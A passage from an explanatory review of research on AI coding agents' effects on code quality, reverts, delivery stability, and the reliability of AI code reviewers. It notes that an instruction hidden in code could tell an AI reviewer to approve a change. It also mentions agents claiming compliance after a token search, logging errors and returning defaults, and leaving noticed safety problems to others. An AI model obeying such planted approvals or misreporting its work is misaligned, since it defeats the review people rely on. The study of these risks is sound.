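*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It dated each adoption from the first Cursor configuration file in the project. It compared these projects with 1,380 others that used the same programming languages and had similar histories but no such file. Like Chen and Stratton's study, it used a staggered difference-in-differences design.

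The study ran SonarQube on the code every month to count warnings and duplicated lines and to score "cognitive complexity", a measure of how hard code is to follow. For example, a loop adds one point to the score, and an `if` inside the loop adds two because the reader has to keep both in mind.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, applied the method to 518 projects in which coding agents had opened at least ten pull requests. It separated projects with no sign of an earlier AI editor from those that already used one. The table shows the average change after adoption, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

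| Outcome | Cursor (806 projects) | Agents, no earlier AI editor (401) | Agents, after an AI editor (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | +36.3%* | +3.1% |
| Lines added | +28.6%* | +76.6%* | −6.3% |
| Duplicated share of lines | +7.0% | +7.9% | −0.9% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3%* | +17.7%* | +19.0% |
| Complexity | +41.6%* | +34.9%* | +42.9%* |

The effects changed over time in ways the averages don't show. In the first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. That gain was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. In projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose from about 21% above the expected level in the month of adoption to about 49% above it five months later.

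The Cursor results held up in several further checks. The rise in complexity was larger where the people who edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the commits, as it should be if Cursor was the cause. It was smaller but still present in projects with at least ten commits a month. (The paper's discussion gives the rise in complexity as about 25%, which doesn't match its own results.)

The follow-up's findings are less certain. In projects that already used an AI editor, complexity began to rise two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the increase. Agarwal and colleagues also found a few other differences between adopters and the comparison projects before adoption, which they describe as concerning.

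The build-up also varies a lot between projects. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data, comparing projects with and without written instructions for AI tools in their codebase. Where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% in projects without instructions and by 27% in those with them. The difference may arise because teams that write instructions are more careful in general, and the researchers present the link as a hypothesis to test.

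### How much of the rise is just more code?

A bigger codebase will contain more warnings even if every line is as good as before. When He and colleagues used a second model that controlled more closely for the growth of each codebase, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings. So warnings built up in Cursor projects mostly because the projects grew. Cursor still raised complexity by about 9%, which means the code also became somewhat harder to follow than its size would explain.

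Cynthia and colleagues found a similar result in the study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Codex's fixes had an average of 0.5 new issues each and Cursor's had 8.3, but a single pull request contained 233 of Cursor's 331 issues. When they divided the issues by the number of lines changed, the typical rates were similar and the differences between agents were not statistically significant, although Cursor's rate remained somewhat higher.

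The test included only 40 fixes from Cursor and 15 from Claude Code, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The study also has no human fixes for comparison and covers each change only at merge. It supports the view that issues grow with the amount of code, but it can't show whether a project's later fixes are worse than its earlier ones.

These projects show little sign of the duplication loop. If agents duplicated more code as codebases grew, the duplicated share of lines should have risen, but neither adoption study found a significant rise. However, SonarQube looks for long runs of matching code, so it would miss most Type-4 clones. Ma and colleagues also found that agents reused less of their own code as they worked through a series of tasks, and GitClear's trends show more duplicated blocks, though the growth has slowed. The details of the loop are plausible, but it remains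 unproven for whole projects.

### Does the extra complexity slow later work?

He and colleagues went further than most researchers by testing whether the build-up affects what a project does next. They related the lines added in one month to the complexity of the code in the month before, and used still earlier values to reduce the risk that some common cause was driving both. They estimated that

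lines added next month ∝ complexity^(−0.718)

If complexity doubles, the number of lines added falls by 39%, because 2^(−0.718) is about 0.61. The paper reports a drop of 64.5%, but that is 2^(0.718) − 1, the increase that would follow if complexity halved. For warnings, the corrected drop is 33%, not the 50.3% in the paper.

Even with the corrected effect, the 41.6% rise in complexity after adopting Cursor would reduce the next month's added lines by 22%. But in the same model, Cursor multiplies added lines by 2.84, so a project would still add more than twice as many lines as before. Complexity would have to grow to more than four times its original level to cancel the gain. He and colleagues accept that the rise in complexity can't explain why the gain vanished within two months, and suggest that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and used it less.

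The paper calls this pattern a "self-reinforcing cycle", which is only partly right. If complex code slows a team down, it also slows the build-up of new complexity. The cycle would reinforce itself if the team responded by giving more work to agents and checking less of it, or if complex code led to more faults in each change. The study didn't measure either. It also measures speed by lines added, so a team that spends a month deleting duplicates would look slow.

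Lost familiarity is the least tested of the three loops. Reviews became slower after firms adopted agents, but a longer queue and heavier revision can explain that even if reviewers know the code as well as before. Most reviewers in the November data already knew the code, but researchers would have to repeat that measurement over several years to detect a decline.

### How long do the faults last?

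Liu and colleagues tracked nearly 465,000 issues that AI commits had introduced and found 22.7% of them still present in the latest version of the code. The number of surviving issues grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. AI tools made far more commits over that period, so the total would have climbed quickly even if each commit had left behind the same number of issues.

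AI commits also removed 439,817 existing code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they added. But they introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed. The study didn't track human commits, so people's code might have left behind a larger or smaller share of problems.

Of the issues less than three months old, 21.3% were still in the code, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If teams repaired a steady share of the backlog each month, as in the model above, far fewer of the older issues would have survived. People seem to either remove an issue early or leave it alone, although the older issues also came from earlier tools and partly from different projects.

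If the hidden-fault loop is real, broad exception handlers should survive longer than faults that crash a program. These handlers were the most common issue, with 41,374 cases, but Liu and colleagues don't give a survival rate for each kind of issue. Two of their examples don't fit this pattern. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a handler that silently discarded any error from reading a data file, and somebody fixed it within hours. In Firecrawl, which collects text from websites, Devin passed a variable that did not exist. That code would raise an exception whenever it ran, but it stayed for 42 days.

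Perhaps few people ran that part of Firecrawl. A fault that raises an exception does so only when the faulty code runs, while a reader or an automatic check can spot a broad exception handler without running anything. Someone who finds the handler may still not know which errors it has already hidden. Two examples aren't conclusive, but they suggest that a fault's survival depends on more than whether it raises an exception.

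### Reverts and later bug fixes

If agents' code were causing many more failures, projects should have to undo it more often. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. The pull requests dated from December 2024 to July 2025 and came from public projects with more than 100 stars.

| Who wrote the change | Merged changes | Reverted within 90 days |
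|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's more often than people's. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the rate for people. Agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to contain a suspicious security pattern, such as a password written into the code (2.9% against 4.6%). These results count against any general claim that agents' code fails more than people's.

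Tasks weren't assigned at random, so Codex may have had easier ones, which could explain some of that gap. The human and agent changes also came from different mixes of projects. All the human changes came from 810 projects that also used agents, but fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests came from those projects.

Kraishan counted a change as reverted if a later commit to the file it altered most had a revert message. This method misses bad code that people rewrote without a revert message, and it might count a revert of someone else's work on the same file. All the agents date from 2025, and private companies may undo changes more or less readily than open-source projects.

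The study also found that no agent's code needed measurably more follow-up work per line than people's. For each change, Kraishan calculated

c = 100F / C

where F is the number of later commits to the most-altered file and C is the number of lines in the whole change. Claude Code's median was 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people.

This measure makes large changes look better than they are, because F covers only one file while C covers them all. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for the median human one. If each were followed by three commits to its main file, the scores would be 0.6 and 5.8, almost the same as the published medians. The plain counts of later commits are more reassuring. They were slightly lower for Claude Code and Cursor than for people, clearly lower for Copilot, and only slightly higher for Codex.

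In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) looked for bugs instead of reverts. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from popular Python projects. They searched for later commits whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "crash", then traced the corrected lines to the earlier change that had last altered them.

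The researchers divided the time each project had used agents into four equal periods. In every period, a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's turned out to contain a bug, but the difference was negligible in size and statistically significant only in the last period. The share for agents also fell over time, most clearly between the second and third periods, whereas it would have risen if failures were accelerating.

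People had less time to find bugs in later changes, which could account for some of that fall. The method can also miss bugs caused by omitted code. If an agent leaves out a check and somebody later adds it, the repair may not alter any existing line, so the bug can't be traced to an earlier change. Even so, the same method, applied to both agents' and people's changes, showed no sign that agents were doing worse.

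### Delivery stability

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys people who work on software about how quickly and reliably their teams deliver it. In 2024, according to TechTarget, each 25% increase in an organisation's AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery speed and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, higher AI adoption was associated with faster delivery. Google Cloud (2025) reported that it was still associated with lower stability.

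The newest publication, DORA's *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), describes instability as a measure of reliability and of how often changes succeed. It warns of an "instability tax" on firms that adopt AI, but InfoQ (2026) reports that this warning is based on the 2025 research. The publication therefore adds a new estimate of the cost of instability, but no new evidence that instability is getting worse.

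Heavier AI users in the 2025 survey reported better code quality but less stable delivery, according to DORA estimates quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk. Google Cloud's explanation is that more changes overwhelm teams with weak automated tests or slow feedback, even if each change is decent. Another possible explanation is that heavy AI users work on newer, less settled products. The survey compares people with different levels of AI use, so it can't show whether a particular team's delivery becomes less stable the longer it uses agents.

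Newer data from two vendors disagree. CircleCI's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit newsletter, 2026) reports on more than 22 million runs of automatic checks from August 2026. The success rate on main branches had recovered from its five-year low, and developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. If problems were compounding, that rate should have kept falling. But Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that measures of quality and stability among 22,000 developers had worsened considerably since its 2025 findings.

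Both results could be right, since a team may learn to get its changes through the checks while more faults slip past them. CircleCI's result is good evidence that one symptom has improved, but doesn't show much about what customers experience. Faros's comparison is limited because the developers, projects and tools it covers may all have changed between the two reports.

### Outages and other traced failures

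A company's own account of an outage can link the failure to a particular change, which a survey can't do. But the company may not say whether a person or an agent wrote the change, and often several people and tools contributed to it. The junior engineer who told Chen and Stratton about outages blamed them on AI-generated changes. This first-hand testimony is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show whether those changes failed more often than the ones people wrote, and nobody seems to have made that comparison across firms.

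Public code histories provide better records of smaller failures, because they show which tool wrote a line and when somebody corrected it. Liu and colleagues describe one such failure in librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras. GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a performance test with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the test failed with an error. A maintainer added the missing definition more than three weeks later.

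An AI-written change clearly caused the fault in librealsense, but the fault broke a test and did not cause an outage. Reports of individual failures like this one show that AI-written code can break software, but they can't show how often it does, because people who investigate a failure have no reason to write about the changes that worked.

### Why reverts, bug reports and outages can disagree

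Suppose an online shop merges three faulty changes in one week. The first crashes the home page, and an engineer reverts it within ten minutes, before anyone files a report. The second charges too much for shipping to Ireland. A customer complains, and a programmer corrects the formula in a new change instead of reverting the old one. The third slowly uses up the server's memory until the whole site goes down, and the team restarts the server and raises the memory limit. The team has recorded one revert, one bug report and one outage, each for a different fault.

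Counts of reverts, bug reports and outages also respond differently to agents. A team can easily revert a small, separate change, but it may have to repair a large one in place because later work already depends on it. If agents write larger changes, reverts could fall while repairs increase. The number of bug reports depends on how a team searches for bugs, so a team that starts using AI tools to search will file more of them even if its code has not changed. Outages are rare, and a single weak point in a system can matter more than hundreds of ordinary faults.

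Some of the disagreement arises because some people look at the failure rate and others at the total number of failures. If 5% of releases fail, a team that goes from 100 releases a month to 140 will go from five failures a month to seven. A study of the revert rate would find no change, but the engineers who get woken at night would be right to say that things had become worse.

A silent failure can be missing from all three counts. The bank's false zero balances would cause no outage, and nobody would revert the change unless they connected it to the wrong charges. If a customer complained, the bank might refund £5 without looking further.

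Hidden faults could therefore keep the number of bug reports steady while the number of faults increases. If there are 100 faults and people notice 60% of them, they file 60 reports. If there are 130 faults and people notice 46%, they still file about 60. Chen and Stratton's data show no rise in bug reports, which is evidence against a large increase in visible failures but much weaker evidence against an increase in silent ones. The same is true of low revert rates. CodeRabbit found more issues in AI pull requests, but that could fit with silent failures either rising or not, since many of the problems a reviewer can point out never cause a failure that anyone reports.

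This reasoning can be pushed too far, because any lack of failures could then count as a sign that the failures are well hidden. Silent faults do leave traces that can be checked. The bank could compare each charge with the account's true balance that day, and the accounting app's makers could count how many exported files were empty. Without waiting for a customer to complain, a company could run such checks on a random sample of old changes, some by agents and some by people, to learn whether agents' code has more silent faults.

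## Can AI reviewers close the gap?

AI reviewers could let a team review more code without taking more of people's time. That would help only if they find the faults that matter, including those the coding agent missed when writing the code.

### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer usually starts when somebody opens a pull request. It collects the changed lines, the code around them and information about the wider codebase, such as which files depend on which, according to *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026). A language model then looks for problems. Some tools filter out likely false alarms or rank the problems by severity before posting them as comments on particular lines or as a summary of the whole change.

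The problems an AI reviewer can find depend on what it is given. With only the diff, it is like a person who sees the two lines of `renewal_charge` and doesn't know that `add_tax` exists. With the whole codebase, it can search for other code that adds tax. It also needs the original request to notice that a discount applies to single items when the customer wanted it on the whole order. If it can run the program, it can click the export button and open the exported file.

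Most AI reviewers only advise. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that where AI tools were the only reviewers, they left comments but never approved a pull request or formally requested changes. A team can give an AI reviewer more power by requiring its approval before merging, or by letting software approve some changes alone, as Meta does with low-risk ones.

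### The case for ending human inspection

*The End of Code Review*, by Martin Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, goes much further. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review agent-written code, and that people step in only when the agent is uncertain or the change is especially risky. The paper bases its argument on earlier studies and includes no new experiment.

Part of the case for AI reviewers is that human review of agents' code gives false assurance. An agent can write hundreds of plausible lines that contain a subtle error, and a person reading the diff will have trouble finding it. The reviewer approves the code because it looks right and the tests pass. Meanwhile, the review queue grows as agents produce more code.

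The rest of the case is about agents' ability and the time people spend on review. Agents solved about 1.7% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs, when first tested, and more than 70% by late 2025. An agent can read whole files, the tests and every function's history, then fix the faults it finds and rerun the tests. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. As agents find more faults, fewer remain for people to find, so at some point human review is no longer worth the time. Monperrus thinks routine changes have already passed that point.

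The reasoning about cost is sound, but SWE-bench is weak evidence that agents have reached that point. It tests whether an agent can fix a bug already described to it, while a reviewer has to find out whether there is a bug at all. The claim about false assurance is also too broad. Reviewers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied asked for more revisions after the firms adopted agents, which would be unlikely if they were approving whatever looked right.

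In response to objections, Monperrus proposes that several agents, perhaps using different models, review each change and that it merge only if all of them agree, to reduce missed defects. Monperrus also proposes that AI reviewers learn to flag uncertain judgements, and recommends specialised models for security because a model may overlook the kinds of weakness it tends to introduce.

AI reviewers have no complete defense against manipulation. Someone could hide an instruction in a comment or other text in the code, telling the AI reviewer to approve the change. Monperrus accepts that nobody has solved this problem and that human reviewers don't face it. This is a serious obstacle for public projects, which receive changes from strangers.

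Monperrus argues that design documents and separate design reviews protect a system's structure better than reading each diff. That may be true of large decisions, but a second tax function can be added in an ordinary two-line change, and a design document is unlikely to mention it. The proposal is more modest than its title, because Monperrus would still have people review new architecture, high-risk changes and regulated code.

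### When the reviewer misses what the author missed

Requiring several agents to agree helps only if they miss different faults. Models from the same family learn from similar data, so if one wrongly assumes `user.id` is a customer number when writing code, another may accept that assumption when reviewing it.

Suppose some changes contain 100 faults and the first reviewer finds 70. If the second reviewer also finds 70%, and its misses have nothing to do with the first reviewer's, it will find 21 of the remaining 30, and 9 will get through. If it finds only 20% of the faults that the first one missed, 24 will get through. If the two miss exactly the same faults, all 30 will get through and the second review will have added nothing. In general, the share that gets through is

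(1 − p)(1 − q)

where p is the share of faults the first reviewer finds and q is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second one finds. A reviewer can do well alone and still have a low q.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives a rough measurement of q. The test used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by the same model in a new session found 56 errors, and a second found 8 of the remaining 94, so q was about 9%. When GPT-5.4 did the second review instead, it found 29 of the 94, so q was about 31%.

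GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. It found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Claude sessions together. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study also relied on a program to decide which comments matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The three single reviews by Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the result depends a lot on which sessions are compared. That variation also counts against the claim in *The End of Code Review* that agents' reviews are deterministic.

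In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex (running GPT-5.5) solve 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code, and had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Programs repaired | Programs broken |
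|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |

Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes, though a second attempt would probably have avoided some of these failures anyway. A different model was not always a better reviewer. Codex repaired no more of Claude's failures than Claude did, and it broke 13 working programs. The best use of the two models was to have Claude write the code and skip the review, which solved 106 problems at about $0.23 each. Having Claude review Codex's code solved 104 at about $0.44 each.

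Real requests are often vaguer than contest problems, which come with exact instructions, and vague instructions can mislead every model at once. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write 48 versions of one program from the same specification, then ran each on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

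Taking the majority answer from three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a similar test with twelve models. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% of it when one model had written all the programs. Both studies concern writing code rather than reviewing it, but they suggest that Monperrus's panel of agents would catch more faults than a single agent, but considerably fewer than multiplying the agents' miss rates would predict.

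### Tests on real pull requests

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 old pull requests from open-source Python projects. Each had introduced a bug that somebody later reported and fixed. The best reviewers, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs and nearly half of the severe ones. They did better when they criticised and revised their own comments before submitting them.

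Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that judged it only by how useful its comments were would rate it highly and would not see how many bugs it missed.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should help people but should not decide what to merge. Even so, a tool that finds a third of these bugs would be well worth having, because the projects had merged all of the changes, so whoever reviewed them had missed every bug. The true figure could be lower, though, because the bugs came from SWE-bench and the models may have seen some of the fixes in training.

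The evaluation by Zhang and colleagues has the opposite bias, because it started from 234 problems that human reviewers had raised in 184 pull requests. They turned each problem into a test that would pass only once the code was corrected. They then had a coding agent revise the code using each AI reviewer's comments, and ran the tests.

| AI reviewer | Human-raised problems resolved | Comments per pull request |
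|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 32.1% | 7.3 |
| Devin | 24.8% | 7.3 |
| PR-Agent | 23.1% | 2.8 |
| Codex | 20.1% | 1.8 |
| At least one of the four | 41.5% | |

If the four tools had missed problems independently of one another, at least one would have resolved about 69% of the problems (1 − 0.679 × 0.752 × 0.769 × 0.799). The actual figure was 41.5%, so the tools often missed the same problems, even though they come from several companies. The tools did worst on documentation and design, which often depend on a project's own conventions.

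Human reviewers score 100% on this benchmark by definition, so it can't show that people find three times as many faults as AI reviewers do. It could also fail a reviewer that found the right problem but suggested a different fix. In one case, a person had asked for a database field without a length limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem but failed because it suggested a higher limit. Most of the tests (82%) checked the text of the code instead of running it. On the 42 that ran the code, the tools resolved between 31% and 38% of the problems, and Codex did as well as Claude Code with a quarter as many comments.

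The models in both benchmarks are several releases old, and current models probably find more faults. Neither benchmark gave people and AI reviewers the same unseen faults to look for, so neither shows which are better at finding them. AI checkers can do much better on a narrower job, as FaithDetector did when it checked agents' reports of their work, but a code reviewer has no stated claims to check and must work out what might be wrong.

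### False alarms and ignored comments

A reviewer that comments on everything will find more faults, but somebody has to read all the comments. In a sample of 92 comments on six pull requests, Zhang and colleagues judged 84% useful. However, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tend to criticise correct code and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. Codex's 13 broken programs show what can happen when an agent acts on such criticism without a person checking it.

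Developers' reactions are another measure of quality, but the figures vary widely. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) found that 300 open-source projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. The adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones. By contrast, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) classed 71% of comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex as useful (37,512 of 53,086).

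Most of this gap probably comes from how the two studies measured success. Cynthia and colleagues mainly counted a comment as useful if a person had marked the discussion as resolved, which a developer can do even after rejecting the advice. Zhong and colleagues checked whether the code had changed to match the suggestion, which is better evidence that the suggestion was used. Even so, an ignored comment may have been right. At least 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended after the first comment, so nobody explained what, if anything, was wrong with it. When developers replied to comments they left unresolved, they most often wrote that the suggestion was incorrect or that the code was intentional.

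Projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers, and 68.4% of those with comments only from people. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the difference partly to noisy comments. They found few important-sounding keywords in the comments on 98 abandoned pull requests, but they didn't check merged ones, so this can't show that noise led anyone to abandon a change. Maintainers may also spend their time on the changes they expect to merge and leave the rest to AI tools.

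### Vendors' figures and the LeadDev survey

Companies that sell AI review tend to publish figures on use and satisfaction. According to Osmani, GitHub says its Copilot reviewer has completed more than 60 million reviews. Qodo, another vendor, reported in 2025 that 80% of pull requests drew no human comments when AI review was switched on. Chowdhury and colleagues quote this figure sceptically, since it could mean that the AI reviewer had already covered everything or that people had stopped looking. Neither figure shows how many faults the tools catch.

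LeadDev's *AI Code Review Report 2026* is also based on a survey sponsored by a vendor, CodeRabbit. Kerner (2026) reports the results. Of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders who took part, 325 finished the questionnaire.

| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Organisation relies on coding agents to review code those agents wrote | 47% |
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivery | 45% |
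| Very confident of understanding AI changes as thoroughly as human ones | 26% |
| Developers still manually review most or all AI code before merging | 82% |
| A person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags | 74% |
| Organisation tracks defects that reach production | 22% |

The 47% is the most worrying figure if models reviewing code miss the same kinds of mistakes they make when writing it. Zhong and colleagues also found that in public projects, 94% of the 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code involved an agent reviewing its own work. But the survey's wording covers several arrangements, including a new session that reads the code without the earlier conversation, which is a better check than the original session approving its own work. CodeRabbit also has a commercial interest in the survey finding, because it sells a separate reviewer to teams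 that might otherwise rely on their coding agent.

The 82% suggests that most of these organisations use AI review in addition to human review. The 26% excludes respondents who were fairly confident, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of respondents fail to understand AI-written code. Verifying what the AI flags is sensible, but it catches only false alarms, not the faults the AI reviewer misses. Because so few organisations track escaped defects, most would have no measure of how often the AI misses a fault.

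*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up, so AI review may not have helped much either.

### Why teams of agents can check less

Adding more agents can weaken checking even when each one works well alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided each job among eight coders. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

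No program could both catch enough sepsis cases and stay within budget. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100, or $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between the two goals, and the teams' programs missed more patients than the single agents' programs did. The share of sepsis cases caught was lower for teams by about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and about 36 with Opus 4.7. The difference was small for the two weaker models.

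The researchers used another model to read the agents' records. Teams had run the finished program on real patient data less often, so they were less likely to see that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did see it. Some agents noted the problem but left it to somebody else because it was outside the part they had been told to write. These differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted statistically for 84% of the sepsis gap. Teams also did worse on a second job, writing a program to recommend news articles, but there the same behaviour accounted for only 16% of the gap.

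Review by other agents did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. But in every version, the reviewers approved one coder's piece at a time. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis job but was unreliable overall.

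In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what the finished system had to do to be safe, and made one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis job, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. On the news job, it brought them nearly to that level with every model except Opus 4.6, for which it closed only part of the gap.

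The experiment used only Claude models and measured how agents handled conflicting goals, so the remedy might work less well against ordinary bugs. But the same weakness could affect a chain of AI reviewers. One agent could approve the `export_invoices` function and another the screen with the export button, without either noticing that the button doesn't call the function. An agent responsible for the whole feature would have a reason to click the button and open the exported file.

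## Which practices limit the damage, and how strong is the evidence?

Adding AI reviewers does not seem to be enough by itself. Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed another 2,590 in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Developers who used AI review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't, probably because people with the longest queues are most likely to use AI. Most still thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

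The survey also asked which other practices had helped most. These are some of the answers:

| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what the change is for and why they made it that way | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
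| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready, with its build passing, before review | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| More people or hours go to review | 31% | 11% |
| Meetings or messages promote a better review culture | 22% | 3% |

In a survey by Newman and colleagues, developers preferred practices that move work from the reviewer to the code's author. The ranking partly reflects how widely known each practice is, because respondents chose among practices they had used or seen. Blocking large changes ranked far down the list, but about 61% of those who knew the practice put it in their top two, close to the 66% for self-review. The survey did not measure whether any practice reduced faults or delays, and only 9% of the people invited responded.

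Disciplined engineering practices may also not be enough. Osmani reports that in data from Faros, the analytics vendor, teams with such practices suffered as much as other teams when AI use rose. The comparison can't show which practices those teams followed, or whether any of the practices targeted agent-written code.

### Before the agent starts

A team can give agents smaller tasks, so that each change has one purpose and a person can read it in one sitting. This could help with all four problems. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that 39.9% of Claude Code's pull requests from early 2025 had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of people's, and that maintainers gave size as one reason for rejecting agents' changes. However, many of the mixed changes combined a feature or a fix with its tests, which a reviewer would want. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*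 (2026) provides better support, with an experiment in which agents followed a rule less and less as they wrote more code in a session.

But splitting the work requires somebody to divide the job and keep the overall design in mind from one session to the next. Ma and colleagues divided the work this way, and duplicates still accumulated. People can also get round a rule about small tasks by cutting a job into pieces that nobody can judge separately.

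To limit duplication, developers can tell the tool to look for existing code first. The closest thing to a trial of this is a study by Ma and colleagues. When they gave one model a list of earlier functions and encouraged it to reuse them, its reuse more than doubled. By the fifth task, 69.3% of the series contained a rewritten function, compared with 89.3% without the list.

The list also made the model search less, opening an average of 13.5 files per task instead of 27.7. The model reused 50.5% of the library functions it needed, down from 58.9% without the list. A list therefore promotes reuse of the functions on it, possibly at the expense of the rest. It also goes out of date unless somebody maintains it. An agent told only to "search first" could run one quick search, find nothing and report that it had complied.

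To prevent needless fallbacks, the instruction should tell the agent to let errors stop the program and say when it may do otherwise. A team might write, "Catch an exception only where the request describes a fallback. Otherwise, let it stop the program." Luo and colleagues found that agents overdid a precaution as much as 68.7 percentage points more often when its limit was left unstated. However, they didn't test direct instructions; their tasks stated facts, such as "this is the final version", from which the agent had to infer the limit.

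A related experiment suggests that agents give fewer wrong answers when they are allowed to say they can't determine the answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents answered questions using data services that sometimes returned wrong data without reporting an error. Even after a warning, 70.1% of the answers were wrong. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%. The experiment didn't test coding, but a coding agent may also supply a default value because it assumes it must return something.

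A program that fails loudly will sometimes stop when a sensible fallback would have kept it running, so somebody has to decide in advance which fallbacks the business wants. An agent can also follow the wording of the instruction by logging the error and then returning 0 anyway.

Prompts of this kind may become less effective as a project grows. *SlopCodeBench* reports that these prompts improved the quality of the first version but did not stop it from declining as agents kept extending their own code.

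### Do agents follow written rules?

Teams usually put standing instructions in a context file, a text file such as `AGENTS.md` that an agent loads at the start of each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the context files of 268 projects with 6,541 commits that agents had made there. Using scripts, the researchers could test 2,053 rules from these files against at least one relevant commit. Agents followed 54.4% of those rules every time, 37.3% never, and the remaining 8.3% some of the time.

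Half of the rules had three or fewer relevant commits, which makes all-or-nothing results likely. But the split remained when Voria and colleagues kept only the rules with five or more relevant commits. So a team that finds agents obeying three of its rules learns little about whether they obey a fourth. The exact percentages are less reliable, because only 67 of the 94 scripts the researchers checked by hand were correct. The study also didn't include a comparison with agents working without context files, so agents might have done some of what the rules required anyway.

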